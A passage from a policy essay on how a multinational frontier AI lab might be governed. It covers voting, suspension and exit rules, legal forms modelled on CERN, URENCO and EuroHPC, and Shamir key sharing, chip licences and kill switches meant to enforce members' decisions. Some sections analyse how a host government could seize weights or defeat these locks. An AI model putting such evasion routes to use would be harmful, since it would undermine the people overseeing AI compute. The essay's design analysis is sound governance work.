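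Even when voting thresholds are set as fractions, a new member can change which groups have enough votes to act. Three cautious founders can pause a run in a council of nine, but they need a fourth vote once a tenth state joins. They might therefore oppose any applicant they expect to be less cautious. With weighted votes, the largest member would resist any newcomer whose votes took away its veto. Forethought's plan avoids this by reserving 23% of the equity for later members from the start, so that the US share never falls. Without such a reserve, members could vote on an applicant and the new distribution of votes together, with both taking effect between training runs.

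### Suspension and expulsion

A two-thirds majority of all CERN member states can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, and the convention doesn't stop the accused state from voting. Petropoulos and colleagues propose penalties that escalate from a temporary loss of votes to restricted access to sensitive technology and finally expulsion. They reserve expulsion for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the lab's mission. They don't specify who would decide or by what majority.

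A government that kept calling for pauses could be charged with obstruction, so the treaty should protect votes and safety objections as legitimate conduct.

Suspending a member can also change the result of other votes. Suppose deploying a model requires three quarters of the votes, and six of nine members are in favour while three are against. The six are one vote short of the seven they need. If they suspend one objector and the rule counts only members with a vote, they need only six and can deploy the model. Suspended members should therefore still count towards the total. However, if there is good evidence that a member has leaked secrets, the safety authority should be able to cut off its access the same day and let the council review the decision later.

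Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on expulsion. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, and the other members would not have enough votes to pass one without the US. The US could therefore veto any penalty against itself.

### Leaving a physics project

CERN's members can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year, 12 to 24 months later. The seven-year minimum commitment that Petropoulos and colleagues attribute to members is counted from the convention's entry into force in 1954, not from the date a state joins. A state that joined today could therefore give notice at once, unless the council had set a minimum period for a programme it had joined.

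Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961. Spain left in 1969, largely to save money, and owed no exit fee under the rules. Its loss was mainly scientific, since it was outside CERN for 14 years while the lab built and opened its next large accelerator. To return in 1983, Spain needed every member's agreement, and the convention required it to contribute to capital spending like any other new member.

The United States left ITER in the late 1990s, after Congress stopped the funding. ITER was then only a design project under an agreement that had run out in 1998, so the US had no obligation to stay. Europe, Japan and Russia went on to design a smaller reactor at roughly half the cost. The US returned in 2003, after the design was complete, so it had lost its influence over the final version, but it later paid the same share of construction costs as most other partners.

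ITER's 2006 founding agreement, in the European Commission's text, is much stricter. No member could give notice in the first ten years, and the host, Euratom, can never leave. Notice takes effect at the end of the following financial year, as at CERN. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating, its share of the cost of dismantling it. The agreement took effect in October 2007, so although some members of Congress wanted the US to leave in 2014, it could not lawfully have given notice before October 2017 or left before the end of 2018. Enforcement is weaker than these terms suggest, because ITER's agreement provides only for consultation, mediation and whatever other procedure both sides accept, whereas CERN's members can take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice.

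CERN ended its cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had been an observer and never a member, so the council could end the relationship by declining to renew a cooperation agreement, without having to expel it. Around 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, and CERN had to replace Russian contributions to the upgrade of its main collider. An AI lab could likewise give associates fixed-term agreements that end unless its council renews them.

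### What a leaver takes from an AI lab

A state that left CERN lost access to its machines, which it could not take home. ITER's members have irrevocable licences to use one another's inventions in publicly funded fusion research, so a member that left could keep using them. An irrevocable right to use a frontier model's weights would be far more dangerous. A state that left an AI lab might also have a copy of the weights, engineers who know how to train the next model, and a data centre on its own territory.

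North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that the notice it gave and then suspended in 1993 still counted. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A notice period does little to stop a government that has already decided to use the capabilities it has.

| Rule for a leaver | Can the lab enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Access ends on the day of notice | Yes, for models on machines the lab controls |
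| Payments continue for a year or two | Only from money it has already collected |
| The leaver gives back its keys to the weights | No, because it could keep copies, but the lab can replace the keys |
| The leaver deletes its copies of the weights | No |
| The leaver forfeits its equity | Yes, because the lab keeps the register of shares |
| The leaver accepts limits on training | Partly, through inspections and control of chip supplies |
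| The leaver hands over a data centre | Only if its government cooperates |

A long notice period also creates a security problem, because a departing member could spend the year collecting secrets. The treaty should require the member to keep paying until the notice period ends, but limit it to publicly available models during that time. Replacing the keys protects the model weights only if no member has ever held a complete copy of them.

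The lab can't make engineers forget what they know, but it could offer citizens of the departing country permanent jobs and help with residence permits. A seized data centre loses value as its chips age, and the lab might be able to switch the chips off remotely.

Limits on training are easiest to check for new frontier models, which need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would be much less likely to notice a government removing the safeguards from a model it had copied, because that takes far less compute.

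Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either. Under general treaty law, a state can normally leave such a treaty only if the others agree or if the parties evidently meant to allow it. Under the draft's rules on good standing, a former member that stayed below the training limit could still share in the profits and trade in AI products. One that resumed frontier training could lose both if the members agreed by the same majority they need for other major decisions.

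A state that forfeited all its equity when it left would have nothing more to lose. The lab could instead buy back the shares in five yearly instalments and stop paying if inspectors found that the state was doing forbidden training. This might deter a government that had left to save money, but would hardly matter to one that expected to build AGI by itself.

Strict exit terms also have a drawback for the members that stay. In Belfield's partnership, the allies' main protection against the US is that they can leave, and a heavy penalty for leaving would weaken them most. Small members should therefore be able to leave without a heavy penalty, as long as they take no secrets with them. Strict terms would also do little to keep the largest member from leaving. If the US left Forethought's project, half of the data centres would be on its territory, and the other founders would have to rely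 on their kill switches and on withholding chips and equipment.

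## Should the lab be a treaty organisation, a company or a partnership?

The lab's legal form determines which court can hear a dispute and whose law that court applies, for example if a departing member refuses to pay what it owes or a dismissed director sues. States have run joint projects as treaty organisations, companies they own, commercial groups under a committee of governments, and bodies under EU law. Bostrom would use an ordinary listed company instead.

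### CERN, a treaty organisation

CERN's founders signed its convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954, after enough of them had ratified it. They could start work before then because a 1952 agreement had already created a provisional council. A joint AI lab would need a similar provisional body.

CERN is a legal person with no shareholders. Its agreements with Switzerland and France, its host countries, make it immune from their courts unless it waives immunity. It works out radiation safety with both countries' regulators under a 2010 agreement, whereas ITER has to obey the French regulator.

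Immunity keeps any one member's courts from taking control of the lab, but it also shuts out people with real grievances. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by two contractors at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt, who claimed to be its employees under German law. German courts had refused to hear them because the agency was immune. The European court accepted this, mainly because the men had other routes, such as the agency's own appeals board. If a joint lab wanted to keep its immunity, its staff tribunal would therefore have to hear contractors too.

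Liability for harm is harder to arrange. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation that supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. The English courts held that its member states did not have to pay its debts, and the creditors settled for £182.5 million. People harmed by a joint lab's model could likewise be unable to claim against its member governments, while the lab itself was immune from suit. The founders could waive the lab's immunity for claims of physical or financial damage and set up a compensation fund, to which each member would contribute a share fixed in the treaty.

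The CERN convention changes only if every member state accepts the amendment. This protects small members, but putting an AI lab's test thresholds in such a text would be dangerous. CERN's council can amend the convention's financial protocol by a vote of two thirds of all members. A lab could keep its principles in the treaty and its thresholds in a similar protocol.

### European XFEL, a company that states own

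In 2003 Germany offered to host an X-ray laser near Hamburg and pay about half the cost. The partner governments signed the convention in November 2009, a few weeks after the company set up to run the laser appeared in the commercial register. The negotiations took nearly seven years, even though a company can be registered in days or weeks.

European XFEL is a GmbH, a private limited company under German law. An international convention commits the governments to the project, and the company builds and runs the laser. Most shareholders are research institutes that the governments chose, such as DESY, the German accelerator centre, which holds more than half the shares. The company has no general immunity, so German authorities inspect it and German courts hear disputes with its staff. If it causes damage, it pays from its own assets, and the shareholders normally risk only what they have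 put in.

A GmbH would suit a joint lab in one respect, because its shareholders can give the managers binding instructions. A council acting as the shareholders' assembly could therefore order a pause. In a German public company (an AG), the management board runs the business on its own responsibility, and shareholders generally can't give it orders.

German law also protects minority shareholders. Changing the articles of a GmbH takes three quarters of the votes cast, no shareholder has to pay in more without agreeing to it, and holders of a tenth of the capital can call a meeting. But the German parliament can change company law, so Germany would make some of the rules for the other members.

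A hostile shareholder is also hard to remove. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Russian institute held about a quarter of European XFEL. CERN could let its cooperation agreement with Russia run out, but German law lets shareholders expel another shareholder only for a serious reason. They also normally have to compensate the expelled shareholder for its shares.

### URENCO, a commercial group under three governments

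In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to enrich uranium together using centrifuges. It took effect in July 1971. URENCO, the commercial group that grew out of the treaty, has an English parent company. The British and Dutch states own a third each, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, share the rest. The group sells its services like any other business, and each plant is subject to its own country's nuclear regulator and employment law.

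A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the group. It deals with security, safeguards against military use and transfers of technology to other countries. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so Germany has a veto even though the German state owns no shares.

In MacAskill's plan, equity brings votes as well as profits. A treaty like Almelo would separate profits from control over dangerous decisions. The US could hold 52% of a lab's equity and take 52% of the profits, while a committee with one vote for each state decided whether model weights could leave the lab. Unanimity would be harder to reach among nine governments than among three.

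URENCO's early history also shows how little such a committee can do to stop individual workers from taking secrets. In the early 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner and had access to centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, which used it to make material for nuclear weapons. Governments that met a few times a year were in no position to notice. At an AI lab, someone with the right access could copy a model's weights much faster than Khan copied designs.

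### EuroHPC, a joint undertaking

Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create joint undertakings for research. The Commission proposes the founding regulation, and EU ministers adopt it by qualified majority after consulting the European Parliament, so national parliaments don't have to ratify it. Seven states signed a declaration on supercomputers in March 2017, and ministers created EuroHPC in September 2018.

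EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and industry associations, and it has no shares. EU staff rules apply to its employees. The EU's courts review its decisions and hear claims for damages, and national courts can hear contract disputes.

Petropoulos and colleagues call a joint undertaking a "natural fit" for their lab, based on a comparative legal analysis they commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit group. They argue that this form would combine the accountability of an EU institution with the flexibility of a technology start-up. They describe the finding as preliminary. A new treaty, by contrast, would need ratification in every member state, and an EU agency is funded mainly from the EU budget, which makes it awkward to give extra votes to states that pay more.

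The promise of flexibility is the less convincing half of their case. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes itself as "a legal and funding entity", and much of its work is buying machines and awarding grants. In one 2026 call, it offered an outside consortium up to €12.5 million for a three-year project. Petropoulos and colleagues want something different, with in-house teams working closely together on sensitive models. They also criticise the governance of the EU's AI Factories programme as unsuited to increasingly autonomous systems. EuroHPC runs that programme, so setting up a joint undertaking evidently doesn't guarantee suitable safety rules.

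Founding the lab by EU regulation causes another problem for the proposed founders from outside the EU. Britain, Switzerland and Canada have no vote among EU ministers, who could amend the regulation without them. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that strategic changes require a supermajority of founders, but this rule would not bind the ministers unless the EU also signed a treaty with the three countries.

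### Bostrom's listed company

Bostrom thinks shares might survive political pressure better than rules invented for a single lab, because courts and governments already respect property rights. If powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they also have a personal reason to resist its seizure. Existing AI companies are fairly close to his model, while a treaty could take years. He notes that no international organisation is publicly known to run a frontier AI project.

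He also argues that a listed company would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

The advantage disappears if the alternative is a joint lab. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, so a lab that belonged equally to all their citizens would score about 0.91. Bostrom's comparison also assumes that influence follows ownership, but his share classes could concentrate votes much more than profits.

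The main objection to a company is that company law gives states too little say over safety. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the board manages the business. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on mergers and changes to the charter, but ordinarily they can't order the company to stop a training run. A government with 20% of the votes could vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but the model might be in use by then. A director it nominated would owe loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, and could not simply obey that government or pass it confidential test results.

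Bostrom relies mainly on the host government's laws for safety, but he gives other governments some options. They could use any treaty rights they have and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. If the company were a public benefit corporation, which has a duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit, they could also sue in American courts for neglect of that purpose. Delaware lets a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed company bring such a case. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and the case would probably last longer than the training run.

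The company's charter could give states more control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. If each founding state had a golden share that let it join others in calling a pause, much of the objection would no longer apply. In the EU, however, judges have struck down several golden shares because they deterred investors from other member states. A company in which nine governments held such rights would also already be close to URENCO.

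### The forms compared

| | CERN | European XFEL | URENCO | EuroHPC | Listed US company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to create | 15 months from signing to entry into force | Nearly seven years from Germany's offer to the convention | 16 months from signing to entry into force | 18 months from declaration to regulation | Days to register, months to list |
| Owners | No shares | Mostly research institutes | Two states and two German companies | No shares | Investors |
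| Courts and regulators | Immune unless it waives immunity | German | Those of each country with a plant | EU courts; national courts for contracts | American; foreign ones for business abroad |
| Staff law | Its own rules and the ILO's tribunal | German | That of each country | EU staff rules | That of each country |
| Who pays for harm | CERN, if it waives immunity or accepts a claim | The company | The company, with special rules for nuclear accidents | EuroHPC | The company |
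| Changing the rules | Every member state | Articles: three quarters of votes cast; convention: governments | Articles: three quarters of votes cast; treaty: governments | EU ministers | Board and shareholders |
| Protection for a minority | One vote each; veto on amendments | Rights under German company law | Each government's veto | Voting rules, which ministers can change | Lawsuits or selling shares |

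For nine allies, a treaty combined with a company looks like the best of these. The treaty is necessary because a shareholder has little protection if the host government seizes the data centre or changes the law. A treaty at least obliges the host not to do so. It should also create the council and the safety authority and give them power over the company. The company could hire engineers at market salaries and rent chips while parliaments ratified the treaty, but the members should delay frontier training until the council had its legal powers. The lab's weights and data centres should be immune from seizure by any member, but people harmed by its models should be able to sue it.

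### The European Future AI Initiative

The lab that seven European states and the Commission launched on 2 December 2026 would also have two layers. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland plan to form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which member states can set up for joint digital projects with the Commission's approval. According to Libnanews, the consortium will pool computing capacity from the states and the EU and will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company. That company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. "European company" usually means a share company that a founder can register in any EU country and that mostly follows that country's law, so the choice of country will matter.

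The Élysée puts the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. Libnanews reports that this includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. Libnanews and Eska's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* both report that the governments are still considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Using those hours in a single two-month run would take about 68,000 chips, enough for a frontier run if one site had them.

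| Matter | What the founders have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Seven states; others may join | Terms and votes for newcomers |
| Ownership | The consortium will be the lab's shareholder | What rights the private partners get for their money |
| Leadership | An advisory committee will help choose it | Who appoints and dismisses the director |
| Compute | The lab divides it among projects; the committee helps write the rules for public resources | Which states and sites supply the hours |
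| Results | Open science, and start-ups where results have commercial uses | Licences for results, models and their parameters |
| Safety | Neither Libnanews nor Eska reports a safety authority | Who can pause a run |

The committee is made up of researchers and entrepreneurs, including Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski, who directs Poland's IDEAS research institute. They sit as individuals and do not represent governments. Eska reports that the founders are still preparing both the consortium and the lab's own legal entity, so the voting rules probably aren't final. EU law already requires a consortium of this type to have an assembly of members and a director, and to give its member states most of the votes. The private partners therefore could not outvote the states even if they paid most of the costs.

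The two layers would make it slow for governments to stop a run. A worried government would need a majority in the consortium's assembly, which would then have to act as shareholder. Depending on where the company registers, its managers might not have to obey. Company law's protections for minority shareholders would not help, because the consortium would be the lab's only shareholder. The founders could avoid this by writing into the company's own statutes that, for example, any two of the seven states can pause a run for two weeks.

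The project may also show how long even a modest design takes to set up. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* discusses a Franco-German plan for a well-funded non-profit lab, which was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The new lab probably grew out of that plan, and according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* it should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The Centre advises against governing such a lab by consensus, which it says hurt earlier European ventures.

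The advice makes sense for hiring and dividing compute, but less sense for publishing a powerful model's weights. Open science could make publication routine, and since the lab chooses its own projects, its managers might decide whether to publish weights unless the consortium's statutes reserve that decision for the states.

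## Can shared cryptographic keys enforce the members' decisions?

Whoever controls the lab's computers could ignore the member states, even on decisions reserved for them. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would launch a nuclear attack without the other's consent, but the bombs were American and worked without Britain's consent. The promise was short-lived, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented the two countries from sharing such decisions.

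If the state that hosts a joint lab's data centre loses a vote on deploying a model, it can deploy the model anyway. Cryptography might prevent this by keeping the weights unreadable, or the chips idle, until enough members have supplied their parts of a key.

### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine founding members with the same rule would need 126 locks, and each would carry 56 keys. Shamir's method enforces the rule by giving each person a single number instead.

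Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it.

1. Someone picks a prime number larger than the secret, here 17. All sums then keep only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3.
2. They pick a multiplier at random from 0 to 16, here 3, and form the line 5 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
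3. They give each member one point on the line. Member 1 gets 8, member 2 gets 11 and member 3 gets 14.
4. They destroy the line and the secret.

If members 1 and 3 meet, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. One step back from member 1's 8 is 5, the secret. Members 2 and 3 see a rise of 3 in one step, and two steps back from member 2's 11 is also 5.

Member 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share of 8 alone. If the secret were 0, the multiplier would have to be 8. If the secret were 10, the multiplier would have to be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and all the multipliers were equally likely. In ordinary whole-number arithmetic, a share of 8 would have revealed that the secret was no larger than 8.

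For a threshold of k members, the line becomes a random curve:

q(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points leave every possible secret equally likely. A lab would encrypt the weights with a single key and split only that key into shares, since it is much smaller than the weights.

With this method, the whole key exists in one place when someone creates the shares, and again when members combine them. Shamir imagines a machine that assembles a company's key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. In a joint lab, that machine would probably stand in the host's building, where the host could alter it to keep a copy. Newer methods let members create a key jointly and sign approvals without assembling it, but the lab still has to decrypt the weights somewhere before it can use them.

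### When keys and votes disagree

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the lab would encrypt the model weights and could decrypt them only if two thirds of the founding members agreed. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could prevent decryption.

The six need not include the United States, although the voting rules give it a veto over major decisions. Of the 130 groups of six or more founders, 37 leave it out, and any of these would have enough shares to recover the key to a model that the US had voted not to release. MacAskill wants the encryption to guard against the US seizing the project, which would explain why the US gets no special share.

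The mismatch also works against the US. It can win ordinary decisions alone with its 52% of the votes, but it would need key shares from five other founders to decrypt the weights. Testing a model, using it internally and resuming a run from a checkpoint all require decrypted weights. If the lab collected the shares each time, four founders could block work they couldn't vote down. If it collected them once and left the weights decrypted, the keys would no longer restrict how the lab used the weights.

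Keys can match votes more closely if members with more votes hold more shares of the key. Shamir suggests giving important people several shares, so that a company's president could sign a cheque alone but three ordinary executives would have to sign together. A joint lab could issue 12 shares, four to the US and one to each of the other eight founders, and require nine to use the key.

| Who agrees | Major decision by vote | Six of nine equal shares | Nine of 12 shares, four held by the US |
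|---|---|---|---|
| US and five others | Passes if they also have two thirds of the votes | Opens | Opens |
| US and four others | Fails | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Six others without the US | Fails | Opens | Stays locked |
| All eight others without the US | Fails | Opens | Stays locked |

The closer match makes the lab more likely to lose access to its model. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of permanently losing its shares during the lab's lifetime, independently of the others. With equal shares, the model becomes unusable only if at least four governments lose theirs, and the probability of that is about 0.06%. With the 12 shares, losing the American ones is enough, so the probability is just over 5%. The US could reduce this risk by storing its four shares at separate sites.

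The lab can replace the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that starts from the same secret. A stolen old share cannot be combined with new ones, but if a member left, any six holders who had kept their old shares could still recover the key. To prevent this, the lab would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete every copy of the old file, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

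Voting rules can also set different thresholds for different uses of a model, but a shared key alone cannot enforce them. Earlier examples required seven of nine votes to deploy a model and eight to release its weights. Once six founders have unlocked the weights for a safety test, whoever controls the machines can also deploy or publish them. Enforcing the separate thresholds would take hardware that controls how the weights are used after decryption.

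### Keys that start and switches that stop

If the lab's chips need new keys from the members to keep running, work stops when the members do nothing, whereas if members have only a stop switch, work continues until they use it. The difference also matters if a host cuts the data centre off from the outside world, because a stop order could not get through, but chips that need a new key would stop on their own.

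Licences with an expiry date make such a key practical, because members do not have to approve every calculation. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents already in use, people periodically sign a licence that contains a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature, counts its own use without a network connection and stops when the licence runs out. The paper treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, and suggests that several stakeholders could share it. By that reasoning, a joint lab's director who held the key alone would have more power than the council.

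The length of the licence limits how long a host could continue a run after a dispute. A 60-day run would need five two-week licences, and a host that defied the council could continue for at most two weeks. Daily licences would cut this to one day, but a single missed signing would stop the run.

The number of signatures has to fit the rules for pausing. If each licence needed seven of nine signatures, an absent government would count as a vote to stop, as it would under a rule requiring seven votes to continue a run. Alternatively, each licence could need five signatures and last two weeks, and any three members could sign a stop order. An absent government would then rarely matter, and the licence would still expire if the host blocked the stop order.

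MacAskill does not specify whether one founder's leader could use the kill switches in his plan alone. Suppose each of the nine leaders' codes has a 1% chance per year of being used by mistake, out of spite or by a thief. If one leader's codes are enough to stop the lab, the chance of such a shutdown is 8.6% a year. If three leaders' codes are needed, and these events are independent, the chance falls to 0.008%.

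However, a switch that needs several people is easier for a host to defeat. To seize the data centres safely, the US would have to deter or persuade all eight of its partners if each could act alone, but only six if three had to act together. This difference could matter because some partners depend on the US for defence more than others.

The effect of the switch matters as much as the number of people needed to use it. Three members could reasonably be allowed to cut the power for two weeks, since the lab could restart afterwards, but a host that had seized the building could restart it too. Only a switch that destroyed keys or chips would work against a determined host, and using it by mistake would cost billions. MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, so one reckless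 leader could not destroy the rest.

### The key to the internet's address book

The best-documented example of shared control over a key comes from the root zone, the top level of the Domain Name System. Digital signatures let computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine, and trust in all of those signatures depends on one key.

IANA, which coordinates internet names and numbers, sets the rules for the key in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Using the key takes three of seven officers, none of whom may be affiliated with the operator, its parent organisation or Verisign, the company that publishes the zone. Restoring the key from its backup takes five of seven shares, held by a different group of people. The operator checks every year that the holders still have their shares, and it must have emergency procedures in case too many shares disappear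 or too few people can travel.

The officers usually meet four times a year. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, they typically authorise the working keys that will sign the zone for three months. The authorisation resembles an expiring licence, because the signatures normally may not extend more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA changed the rules so that the operator could prepare signatures further ahead if a disaster threatened later ceremonies.

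APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) is a witness's account of a key ceremony. The key stays inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering. The organisers invite witnesses from the internet community so that outsiders will trust the result. The protection comes more from locked boxes, sealed bags and people watching each other than from secrecy. The policy prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for every officer's smart card, and publishes it.

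The precedent is weaker evidence on whether shared keys would hold up against a hostile host government. The key holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from countries including Trinidad and Tobago and the Netherlands, but they take part as individuals and do not represent governments. Both of the secure facilities are in the United States. If the US government seized them, computers elsewhere could make the key worthless by no longer trusting it, but a seized AI model would work just as well as before.

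### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States shared control of Thor missiles under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958). Britain owned and operated the American-made missiles, the US kept the nuclear warheads, and launching was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, stressed that this meant the governments and not their military commanders (Hansard, 1958).

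For each of the 60 missiles, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government had a physical veto (Twigge and Scott, *The Other Other Missiles of October*, 2000).

The original plan was safer because the US would have stored the warheads separately. Preparing the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on the storage site, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two countries decided to attach the warheads. The US Secretary of State was advised that America's only real control would then be one of the keys. A joint lab would face similar pressure to leave its weights unlocked, since engineers use them all day.

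The dual-key system was imperfect. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. One former launch officer recalled that inventing ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm a missile without American consent, but they consider it almost inconceivable that the US could have overridden Britain, because only one American took part in each launch. The government whose people ran the equipment had the more secure veto, and in a joint lab that would be the host government.

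Later arrangements relied more on promises. *A matter of joint decision* examines the Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. When US cruise missiles were due to arrive in the 1980s, the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told Parliament that the US would own and operate them under agreed arrangements for joint control, in contrast to Thor's dual key (Hansard, 1983), so Britain would have had no key of its own.

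### What chips can do in 2026

Chip makers already sell confidential computing, which is part of what a shared lock would need. It encrypts data outside the processor and lets a chip prove which software it is running. In principle, the members could send the key to the weights only to chips that had given this proof, so the host's staff would never see it. In April 2025, this protection did not yet cover work spread across several graphics processors, as any frontier model would require, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of processors would support it.

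Nvidia also uses these functions to locate its chips. Its software estimates a chip's position from the time signals take to reach the company's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 processors. The tool reports where chips are but does not lock them.

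The proposed Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track advanced processors and tell the US government if they suspected that prohibited users had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December it was close to being added to the annual defence bill but had not become law, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would send this information to one government, but a joint lab would need it to go to the council.

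| Stage | Mechanism | Use to a joint lab |
|---|---|---|
| On sale or in use | Confidential computing | Limits who can read the weights |
| On sale or in use | Location checks, power monitoring, site inspections | Shows members what the host is doing |
| Research prototypes | Protection against copying a secure device's state or resetting it | Stops a host from reusing an old licence |
| Proposed or in development | Licences that the chip enforces, off-switches, remote disablement | Stops computation without the host's help |
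| Proposed | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Enforces different rules for training, testing and deployment |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms and finds a similar gap. Governments can already require operators to report their computing, but chips that refuse to run without a licence still need research and development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the work that produced the prototypes as part of the foundation for trustworthy records of training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licences alongside flexible guarantees, which it calls "conceptual", to reduce risks sooner.

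Petrie and colleagues propose to enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. That processor could let weights leave only in encrypted form, readable by approved devices, and could require several states to approve a large training run. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Opening the case would erase the secrets stored inside and could permanently disable the chip. The design would prevent anyone from triggering this response remotely, so distant governments could not use it as a kill switch.

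They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. They want the design to be open source so that rival states can check it. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the US access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. The same suspicion could arise inside a joint lab. If one member's company could sign updates for the chips, that member's government might be able to order the company to change the lock.

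### What a host could still do

Chips have to decrypt a frontier model to run it, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow. Confidential computing makes the decrypted copy harder to reach, but the host has physical access to the hardware for as long as the lab operates. MacAskill's example of defection is the US taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. The model would probably be running by then, which is when encryption protects it least.

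If the host extracts a copy of the weights, the members cannot recall it, and new keys would protect only later models. The host could run that copy on other chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips without the new controls will stay in service for a long time. Locking the weights also would not stop a host from training a new model on the seized machines, though chips that enforced licences might.

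The locks could also fail even if everyone behaved well. Officials can lose shares, and a change of government could leave two people claiming the same one. The lab could copy the root zone's yearly inventory and rehearse recovery with a harmless model. A recovery procedure that bypassed the members would give the host a way in, so recovery should require at least as many members as opening the lock does.

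Shared keys would still be useful against people weaker than a state. A thief, a disloyal engineer or a dismissed director could not open the stored weights with a single share. Shared keys would mainly delay a host government. Cutting into sealed hardware and replacing its software might take weeks or months, depending on the design, and the engineers might refuse to help.

Locks would also make a breach harder to hide or deny. Without them, a host that ignored a vote could claim that the vote was invalid or that the staff had misunderstood. Broken seals, erased keys and chips that could no longer prove what they were running would be difficult to explain away, and the signatures on each licence would show which governments had approved it. The other members could respond by stopping payments and withholding chips or the machines that make them. This threat would be strongest while the host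 still needed new hardware, and much weaker once it had a finished model it could run without the other members.
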